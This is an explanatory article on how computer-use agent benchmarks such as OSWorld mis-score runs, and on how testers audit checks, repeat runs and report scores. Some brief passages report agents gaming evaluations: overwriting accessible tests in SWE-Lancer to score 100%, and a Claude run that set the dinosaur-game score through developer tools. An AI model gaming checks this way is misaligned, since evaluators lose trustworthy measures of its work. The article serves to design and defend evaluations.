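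The annotators also disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. Disagreement was likely because these runs were deliberately chosen as harder cases, but the 95% interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences in the annotators' judgement.

When Dong, Ma and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Reviewers of a benchmark that keeps only text logs would therefore miss many of its errors.

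Asking what the agent did wrong makes sense only after confirming that the failure is real. In 36 of the 122 real failures, the agent's main problem was repeating an action that had no effect. In one, it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and OSWorld's error rates apply to its 20 failures. About 2.8 of those failures are false (20 × 8/57), and about 0.7 come from broken tasks (20 × 2/57). Crediting the false failures and dropping the broken tasks gives

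(80 + 2.8) / (100 − 0.7) = 83.4%

This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that all 80 passes were correct, because Dong, Ma and colleagues did not sample any. If five were false, the corrected score would be 78.4%, below the original.

The same correction would raise a weaker agent's score by more, from 40% to 49.5%, and shrink the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 34. But the share of wrong verdicts is unlikely to be the same for both. If five of the 100 tasks are impossible to pass, they make up 8% of the weaker agent's 60 failures and 25% of the stronger agent's 20. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may therefore come from the benchmark. On a test where the best agents score above 80%, every failure is worth reading.

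### Errors in OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks rather than recorded runs, and estimated that about 10% of them have serious errors, including checks that are too lax. It based this estimate on how often its two reviewers agreed.

In one task, the user wants to see rental cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The check is too strict because it also requires pickup and return times of 12 PM, which are not in the instruction. An agent that leaves a different time selected fails even though it has done what the user asked. The task author could add the time to the instruction or accept any time of day.

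The check for one spreadsheet task can produce a false pass. The sheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user says the cells are too big and asks to zoom out a little. The check requires only that the zoom has decreased, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% also passes. Checking for a range of acceptable zoom levels would be better, although the task designer would have to decide how much "a little" is.

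Other errors are unrelated to how strict the check is. In a task to find a median price, the reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another task, a user says that Chrome always opens an unwanted website and asks, "What should I do?" An agent that replies with advice has answered the question, but the check requires it to change the settings. A third task mentions an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI could not identify.

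Many false failures arise because whoever wrote the check did not think of every good solution. One example from XLANG Lab's repair of OSWorld is a task that asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while selecting them separately does not, but both results are acceptable. Another task asks the agent to join two CSV files without saying what to do with the header rows, so the repaired check had to accept every reasonable way of joining them.

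XLANG Lab's fixes included storing several accepted solutions, allowing small differences in colour, and ignoring dollar signs in currency cells. Each fix makes the check more lenient. A colour tolerance wide enough to accept every reasonable purple might also accept a blue, so the check's author should test a repaired check on wrong results as well as right ones.

### How false passes arise

False passes probably get less attention than false failures, because developers have a reason to report an error when their agent is wrongly failed but not when it is wrongly passed. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) searched for both kinds in six benchmarks, mostly of coding, tool use and command-line work, and found that overly lenient checks were more common than overly strict ones. For one of the six, a set of professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam, a language model proposed faults and a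 second model tried to refute them. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

Many false passes come from checks that don't test every requirement. One check in *Agents' Last Exam* compares five totals from a set of processed transactions but doesn't test which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to an unknown customer. *OSWorld 2.0*'s reviewers describe a similar risk in a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the way, a driving route can pass. The remedy is to list every requirement in the instruction and include a condition for each one in the check.

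A change can also look right at the end of the run but not last. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair faulty server software, and the harness restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again before it gives credit. A desktop check could close and reopen an application to confirm that a new setting is still there.

False passes can also occur when the agent can access the reference answer or the check itself. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, left its tests where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without completing any task. Evaluators can prevent this by scoring on the host, as OSWorld does, or by uploading the check only after the agent stops.

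The check should also not rely on a value that the agent can edit when a more reliable source exists. *Anchor* (2026) tests agents on purchasing tasks in the business program Odoo, where the agent can change the price on an order. Its check calculates the cost from the vendors' offers, so the agent can't make an order look cheaper by typing in a low price.

Some checks give credit for doing nothing. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can score 38% by sending only empty replies, while a GPT-4o agent scores 35%. Desktop benchmarks have a related problem with agents that declare every task infeasible. In both cases, it helps to require a correct explanation of why the task can't be done.

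### Model judges make both kinds of error

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured both error rates for language models that judge web tasks. They built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria before it sees the run and then selects the most relevant screenshots for each one. It also looks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. They compared it with two older judges, using 140 runs that experts had labelled:

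| Judge | Model | Bad runs it passed | Good runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Giving the older judges a newer model reduced false passes but greatly increased false failures. The Universal Verifier almost eliminated false passes in this set but still rejected about a third of the good runs. On a second set of 106 runs, labeled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of the bad runs and failed 31% of the good ones.

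The effect on a score depends on both rates. If an agent's true success rate is p, the judge fails a share f of good runs, and it passes a share g of bad ones, then the expected score is

s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

An agent that truly succeeds half the time would score 60.5% with WebVoyager's original judge and 34.5% with the Universal Verifier. A weaker agent with a true success rate of 20% would score 51.2% and 14.4%. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 9.3 points with the first judge and 20.1 with the second. If the error rates are the same for both agents, the judge multiplies the true gap by one minus the sum of its false-pass and false-failure rates (1 − f − g). False passes and false failures can partly cancel out in one agent's score, but they always make it harder to tell two agents apart.

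Human labels can also be too generous. After the outside annotators had judged whether the agent succeeded, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasons. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier's reasons may have revealed real mistakes, though some annotators may have deferred to it. Either way, a quick look at the final screen is a poor way to audit passes. Reviewers should have the instruction's requirements in front of them and look for evidence on each one.

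### A procedure for testing a check

The author of a task can catch most of these errors before any agent attempts it:

1. **A known correct solution must pass.** A script carries out the task in the real environment, and the usual check scores the result. A failure may reveal a missing file, a wrong reference answer or an impossible task. *Anchor*'s solutions pass on all 300 of its tasks. But if the same person wrote the solution and the check, both may contain the same misunderstanding.
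2. **Inaction must fail.** The harness prepares the task and runs the check at once. *Anchor* scores zero on all 300 tasks in this test, which shows that none of them starts out solved. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds a run in which the agent states the required result without making the required changes. This should also fail. Infeasible tasks need a different version of the test, in which inaction fails unless the agent also reports the problem.
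3. **Alternative solutions must pass.** The author lists the choices that the instruction leaves open, such as the file's layout or the method used, and prepares a correct result for each. For tasks with a model judge, this includes rewording the answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, it rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks.
4. **Near misses must fail.** The author takes a correct result and breaks one requirement at a time.
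5. **People must solve the task afresh.** They should have only the instruction and the starting state, and should not have seen the reference answer. Someone who rents the car for 10 AM will reveal that the check has an unstated requirement.

For the bookkeeping task, the prepared results might include these:

| Result given to the check | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Every receipt entered, older rows unchanged | Pass |
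| Untouched spreadsheet | Fail |
| Amounts entered as formulas that give the right values | Pass |
| One receipt missing | Fail |
| One amount with two digits swapped | Fail |
| Every receipt entered, but another sheet deleted | Fail |

Near misses are necessary because inaction is easy to reject. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 33 whose checks rejected inaction but accepted a near miss. For the same reason, *MLOps-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning software, uses a plausible but incomplete solution as its negative test. A typical one adds the requested function but skips a safety check on the input.

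A person should confirm that each near miss is wrong, especially if a program generated it. Zhang and colleagues truncated or corrupted correct solutions to tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 44 of the 133 altered versions passed the benchmark's checks. In 34 of those 44, the result still met every requirement, often because the missing line did nothing important, so only 10 were false passes.

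The author can also test the set of prepared results. Zhang and colleagues do this by removing one condition from the check at a time and seeing whether any verdict changes. If none does, no prepared result tests that condition. In the bookkeeping example, removing the condition on other sheets should change the last row from a fail to a pass.

Finally, the check has to be repeatable. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* requires that scoring the same result twice gives the same verdict, that scoring leaves the result unchanged, and that the order of the runs does not matter. A check that saves the spreadsheet before reading it could change the result, so it should work on a copy where possible. Model judges are particularly likely to give different verdicts on the same result. The MCP-Atlas judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input twice, even with the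 sampling temperature set to zero.

### OSWorld 2.0's review and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*OSWORLD 2.0* puts each task through a three-stage review:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the scoring rules and tries the expected solutions.
2. Two people independently complete the whole task. They check that it is solvable, that the scoring rules match the request, and that the weights of the checkpoints are balanced.
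3. Several leading agents attempt the task, and reviewers read their runs for unexpected solutions and gaps in the scoring.

Any disagreement leads to a revision, and the team removes tasks it cannot make clear and feasible. Reviewers also look for ways to earn credit without doing the work and for acceptable results that lose marks over harmless differences in format.

This covers much of the five-part procedure, and the agent runs also show solutions that neither the author nor the human testers thought of, which prepared results cannot do. But an agent run helps test the check only if the agent gets far enough to reach it. The best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks in June 2026, so some faults on the hardest tasks may become visible only as agents improve.

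The more general Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues developed from 17 benchmarks and earlier studies, separates task validity from outcome validity. A task is valid if any agent with the skill being tested can complete it, and no agent can complete it without using that skill. The outcome is valid if the check passes every successful run and no others. A rental website that blocks every agent makes the task invalid, while the unstated 12 PM requirement makes the outcome invalid.

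The checklist has three requirements for checks on a computer's final state. The reference must include every state that a successful agent could reach. The check must cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. The correct state must be complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to produce it. Other items are an automatic solver, complete isolation from the reference answers, and a look at any surprising results in early runs.

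That last item helped Zhu and colleagues repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Agents kept succeeding at one kind of task, which turned out to have a shortcut, and removing the shortcut lowered their success rates by 10%. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

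A checklist is quick to apply to someone else's benchmark and can expose a general weakness, such as poor isolation. It won't reveal an error in a specific value, such as a median that should be 25.27, unless someone does the calculation. OSWorld 2.0's review is better at finding such errors, but it takes at least two people per task, and each may need hours. A new benchmark needs a checklist to guide its design and people to work through the finished tasks.

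### Auditing a benchmark after release

Language models can reduce the work of auditing. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those involving agents or tools. Experts reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%, so the true rates may be lower. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had already fixed independently.

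*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. At these levels of accuracy, an automated audit is a good way to choose which tasks a person should examine first, but it should not remove tasks or change scores by itself. A tester can confirm a suspected fault by running the actual check on a result built to expose it.

An audit of recorded runs should sample passes as well as failures, since reviewing failures alone can only raise an agent's score. It should also include several agents, because each may find a different gap in the check. Even a fairly large sample leaves some uncertainty; if reviewers find five false passes among 100, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. After repairing a check, the maintainers should apply it to the saved results of every agent, including those whose scores nobody questioned.

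## Repeat the runs and report the score

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when the tester restores the same snapshot and gives the same instruction. One run per task is enough for an average score, but testers learn little from it about whether a user could rely on the agent.

### Why identical starts give different results

Some of the variation comes from the model, which normally picks each word or coordinate at random from a set of likely ones. Some comes from the computer, such as varying page-load times. Small differences grow because a different click leads to a different screen, and every later step depends on that screen.

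An ambiguous instruction can also make results vary. If it has two reasonable readings, the agent may follow one in some runs and the other in the rest, and the success check may accept only one of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore distinguish three possible causes of unreliable results: randomness during the run, ambiguity in the task, and differences in the agent's strategy.

### Pass@k and pass^k

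Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

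Suppose runs A, B and C succeed and run D fails. Four runs make six pairs, and both runs succeed in three of them (AB, AC and BC), so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 = 1. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2. This method overestimates pass^2 on average because it allows a successful run to be paired with itself.

An average score can hide large differences in reliability. One agent might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run. Both average 50%, but the first has a pass^10 (the chance of solving a task in all ten runs) of 50%, and the second has a pass^10 of about 0.1%.

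Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On roughly two tasks in five, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The 78% figure shows what the agent can sometimes do, which is useful if a person or program will pick out the successful run. A user who runs a task only once should expect the average success rate across runs, which lies between the two figures, and can't know in advance which tasks are unreliable.

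### What makes agents more or less reliable

The same researchers changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times. In the first group below, they removed random sampling and ran the model so that its output didn't depend on how many requests the server was handling at once. In the second, they changed the desktop's appearance without affecting the task. In the third, they rewrote the instructions to state what the check required. All figures are percentages of OSWorld tasks.

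| Change | Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 → 29.3 | 22.2 → 16.6 |
| | OpenCUA | 22.6 → 25.9 | 12.5 → 18.0 |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 → 29.0 | 15.2 → 20.5 |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 | 57.6 → 56.1 | 45.4 → 41.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 61.2 → 55.7 |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 → 51.6 | 35.7 → 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6 → 68.1 | 45.4 → 57.6 |
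| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 → 73.1 | 61.2 → 67.3 |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 → 55.5 | 35.7 → 38.2 |

To judge whether such changes could be chance, they used two paired tests, which compare each task with itself. McNemar's test counts the tasks that the agent solved in all three runs only after the change (b) and only before it (c), and ignores the rest:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If 30 tasks became reliable and 10 stopped being reliable, χ² is 400/40 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same net gain of 20 would not be significant if 70 tasks had become reliable and 50 had stopped being reliable.

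McNemar's test misses the improvement when a task goes from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can detect such changes. It ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. Kimi's gain from clearer instructions was significant only on the Wilcoxon test, so Kimi succeeded more often on many tasks without becoming fully reliable on many more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a result significant if it passes either test, which raises the chance of a false alarm somewhat above 5%.

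Removing random sampling significantly affected all three small models, but it made Qwen worse. Also giving each model a fixed plan brought Qwen back to about where it started and had little further effect on OpenCUA. Under the cosmetic changes, only Claude's losses were significant.

Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger models. But the researchers used the checks' code to write them, so part of the gain reflects how often OSWorld's original instructions don't match its checks. In another experiment, a simulated user let the agent retry up to five times. When the user said only that the attempt had failed, GPT-5 solved 55.7% of tasks in all three runs, slightly less than the 57.6% it solved with clear instructions and no retries. When the user also explained what was wrong, it solved 63.2%. A tester who finds a task with very uneven results should probably reread its instruction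 before blaming the agent.

### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the things users might ask for, and a different sample would give a different score. For a success rate p on n tasks, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Claude Opus 4.8 led OSWorld 2.0 in June, completing 20.6% of 108 tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108), or 7.6 points, so the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 13% to 28%. An agent that scores 80% on OSWorld's 361 tasks has a margin of 4.1 points.

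The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For five successes in 108, or 4.6%, it gives a range of 0.7% to 8.6%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives 2.0% to 10.4%.

Repeating the runs reduces this error less than one might expect. The variance of an average score is

(B + W/r) / n

where B is the variance in difficulty between tasks, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and r is the number of runs per task. More runs shrink only W. GPT-5's results in the table above imply that W makes up between a quarter and a half of the total. On 361 tasks, its margin would be 5.1 points with one run per task, between 4.2 and 4.7 with three, and at least 3.6 however many runs the tester added.

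Spending a budget on more tasks gives a more precise average score than spending it on repeated runs, but only repeated runs can measure reliability. Repeating long tasks is expensive, since a single pass through OSWorld 2.0 with Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800. A tester may have to repeat only a random subset of tasks, chosen before seeing any results.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

In June, Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of OSWorld 2.0's tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. If the two agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be 9.9 percentage points, more than the 7.6 points between them. But they did the same tasks, so only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed are evidence of which is better.

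The scores alone don't show how many tasks only one agent solved. If both agents solved the same 12 tasks, Opus alone solved another 10 and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 2. McNemar's χ² is then 64/12 = 5.3, and an exact calculation, which is safer with so few tasks, gives a p-value of 0.04. If they had only 4 successes in common, the counts would be 18 and 10, χ² would be 2.3, and the same difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

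A paired comparison needs each agent's result on each task. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, these results are public for eight agents on all 108 tasks. When developers publish only a total score, no one else can make this comparison.

Partial scores need another method, such as a paired bootstrap. The tester randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the agents' scores on that set. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 2,910 short tasks with web controls such as date pickers. GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher with plain screenshots than with numbered boxes, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.3. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have widened the margin from ±1.5 points to about ±2.0.

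If a benchmark has several variants of each task, as MacAgentBench does, the tester should draw all the variants of a task together. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

### What a report has to state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The release or date, and any task the tester edited |
| Environment | The versions of the operating system and applications, the machine type and the network access |
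| Exclusions | Which tasks have no score, and whether they count as failures |
| Model | The exact version and reasoning effort |
| Harness | Its name and version, and what the agent observes |
| Tools | Whether the agent can run code or send several actions per step |
| Step budget | The limit, and what counts as a step |
| Runs | The number per task, and whether the score is an average, the best run or the share solved every time |
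| Measure | Binary or partial, and which model judges any open-ended parts |
| Reruns | How many, and the reason for each |

The harness can change the score substantially. *StateAct* describes one that works mainly through code and hands a few subgoals to a separate agent that clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, this harness raised Opus 4.8's score from 20.6% to 26.9% and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%, at about a ninth of the cost per task. What the agent sees and how it points can matter even more. In one shared harness, Guan and colleagues measured 83.1% for GPT-5 mini when it could use the accessibility tree and 48.9% when it had to work from pixels.

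A percentage alone may not show whether tasks were excluded. Snorkel AI, a research partner on the project, publishes the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, where the best entry for Claude Opus 5 has a binary score of 44.33%. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that figure, since 48 would be 44.44%, but 43 out of 97 does. If the other 11 tasks had no score and counted as failures, the result would be 39.8%. The figure could also be an average over several runs, but readers can't tell because the leaderboard doesn't give the number of runs.

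The score also depends on whether a lab reports its best run or an average. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, describes Google's OSWorld 2.0 score for Gemini 4 Argon as the best of three runs and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 as an average of five. If a model's total varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of three will typically be about 1.7 points above the average.

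### Scores from developers and from maintainers

A developer that runs its own tests knows how to get the most from its model and can publish the results on launch day. But it also chooses the harness, the settings and which run to report. XLANG Lab complains that testers outside its platform had ended up using separate environments, and that some had modified tasks to get higher scores. People who found errors had little reason to report them.

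The lab's verified runs use uniform settings, and its website lists them separately from the scores that developers report. But a single verified run is no more precise than any other single run, and the maintainers may configure an unfamiliar model poorly.

A developer's own score can agree closely with the one the benchmark's maintainers measure. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's OSWorld-Verified result for Claude Fable 5 as 85.0%, and Yutori reports that the maintainers measured 86.0% in a single run. The one-point gap is about four tasks, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

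A developer's reported score can change even when the model doesn't. Steel.dev also records that Anthropic replaced its original 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview after revising its harness. R&D World lists 85.4% for the same model, presumably the newer figure. If so, comparing the old score with a competitor's new one would have skewed the comparison in the competitor's favor by almost six points because of the harness.

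### OSWorld 2.0 scores since June 2026

Developers now mostly quote partial scores for OSWorld 2.0, although its primary measure is binary completion. OpenAI announced 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) without naming the measure. This is a partial score, since the same table lists Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, its partial score, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard has Sol at 62.72% partial and 27.34% binary. Others quote OpenAI's figure before rounding, as 62.57%.

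Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports a 73% "success rate" for its agent, Sai, but this is also a partial score. Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks.

The table shows the main results as percentages. The rows for Meta, Google, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's row for Opus 5, come from Steel.dev's summaries of what the developers published.

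| System | Reported by | Tasks | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June release | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not stated | 62.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Not stated | 70.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | Not stated | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | OSWorld 2.1, according to Simular | 77.7 | 44.3 |
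| Sai | Simular | OSWorld 2.0 | 73.0 | 28.3 |
| Sai | Simular | OSWorld 2.1 | 77.3 | 41.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 66.9 | 32.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August release, offline tasks | 69.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks | 72.6 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9 | 41.7 |

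Even the same developer can report different scores for the same model. Steel.dev lists a second partial score from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% on the offline tasks in the August release, which is about three points higher than the launch score. The difference could come from the new release, the smaller set of tasks or the simulated delays that OpenAI used in the second test.

Agents have clearly improved a great deal since June, but it is harder to tell by how much, because most of the large increases are between results from different releases or task subsets. Sai and Opus 5 have nearly the same partial score on OSWorld 2.1, so Simular's headline claim to have beaten Opus rests on the older comparison. Simular also reports 79.4% for Sai "counting repeated runs" but doesn't explain how it counted them, so 77.3% is the safer figure.

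The binary scores also vary more between reports than the partial scores do. Simular puts GPT-5.6 Sol's binary score at 23.14% and Snorkel AI puts it at 27.34%, but their partial scores are almost the same. One missed condition is enough to fail a task, so small differences between runs can change the result of several tasks. Trackers also show different measures, with Epoch AI charting the binary score and Steel.dev ranking by the partial one.

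### When the tasks change

Snorkel AI's two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort differ by 9.4 points on the partial score and 12.9 on the binary score. If Simular's account of the higher entry is right, updating the benchmark can raise a score more than moving to the next generation of the model.

New releases can also make a check stricter. One OSWorld 2.0 task asks the agent to reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. According to Simular, Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent it to the server, and the older check passed the run. The current check gives zero to any run that opens those tools. It still accepts Sai's method, which was to write a program that watched the screen and jumped over the obstacles.

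The original benchmark keeps changing as well. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's instructions, or roughly 36 tasks, had changed since the July 2025 repair. If the new wording lets an agent pass a third of those tasks after failing them before, its score rises by more than three points even though the agent hasn't improved. Epoch AI also found that people often drop the word "Verified" and call every version OSWorld.

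A developer can separate the two effects by running an older model on the new release. If the old model gains five points and the new model scores twelve points above the old model's original result, about seven of those twelve points come from the new model. A developer who kept the result for each task can also report a second score on only the unchanged tasks, which needs no new runs. The AI Alliance's *OSWorld Degraded* page has a place for similar records, a "reproducibility journal" of how reference agents score on different versions and infrastructure.

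### Fixed, versioned and self-evolving tasks

Scores are easiest to compare over time when the tasks stay fixed, but strong agents eventually solve nearly all of them, and developers have years to train on similar material. Shen and colleagues plan to release OS-Omni in waves of 300 tasks, each with harder tasks and more simulated applications than the last. Agents can be compared directly within a wave, but a lower score on a later wave might mean only that the tasks got harder, so at least one agent has to run on both.

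Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, go further and let software rewrite the tasks. Their system, CUA-SEE, starts from OSWorld tasks and works in rounds:

1. Several agents attempt the current tasks, and the system sets aside runs that failed because of the set-up.
2. It sorts the tasks by how the agents did, for example into those that all of them solve and those that separate them.
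3. It writes harder or broader versions that keep each task's central demand, and rejects any that would need more than 85% of the step budget.
4. It keeps, changes, removes or adds conditions in the success check to match.
5. One model constructs a finished result and another tests whether it really meets the request.

Between the first and fourth rounds of rewriting, the agents' average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5, and their runs grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps. The harder tasks did not obviously separate the agents better. Four of the five agents completed between 73% and 89% of the original tasks, but only between 13% and 19% of the fourth-round tasks.

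The checks are a bigger concern. They agreed with people's judgements of the runs 84.0% of the time, and the remaining 16% is a lot of error compared with a six-point spread between agents.

CUA-SEE also has a mode that adapts to a single agent, giving it a harder task after a clean success and an easier one after a clean failure. This mode is useful for finding where a developer's own model fails, but it can't be used to rank agents because each one gets different tasks.

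Versioned releases are the best of the three for published scores, as long as maintainers keep old versions available and run a few reference agents on each new one. Self-evolving tasks could become candidates for the next release once people have solved them and tested their checks.
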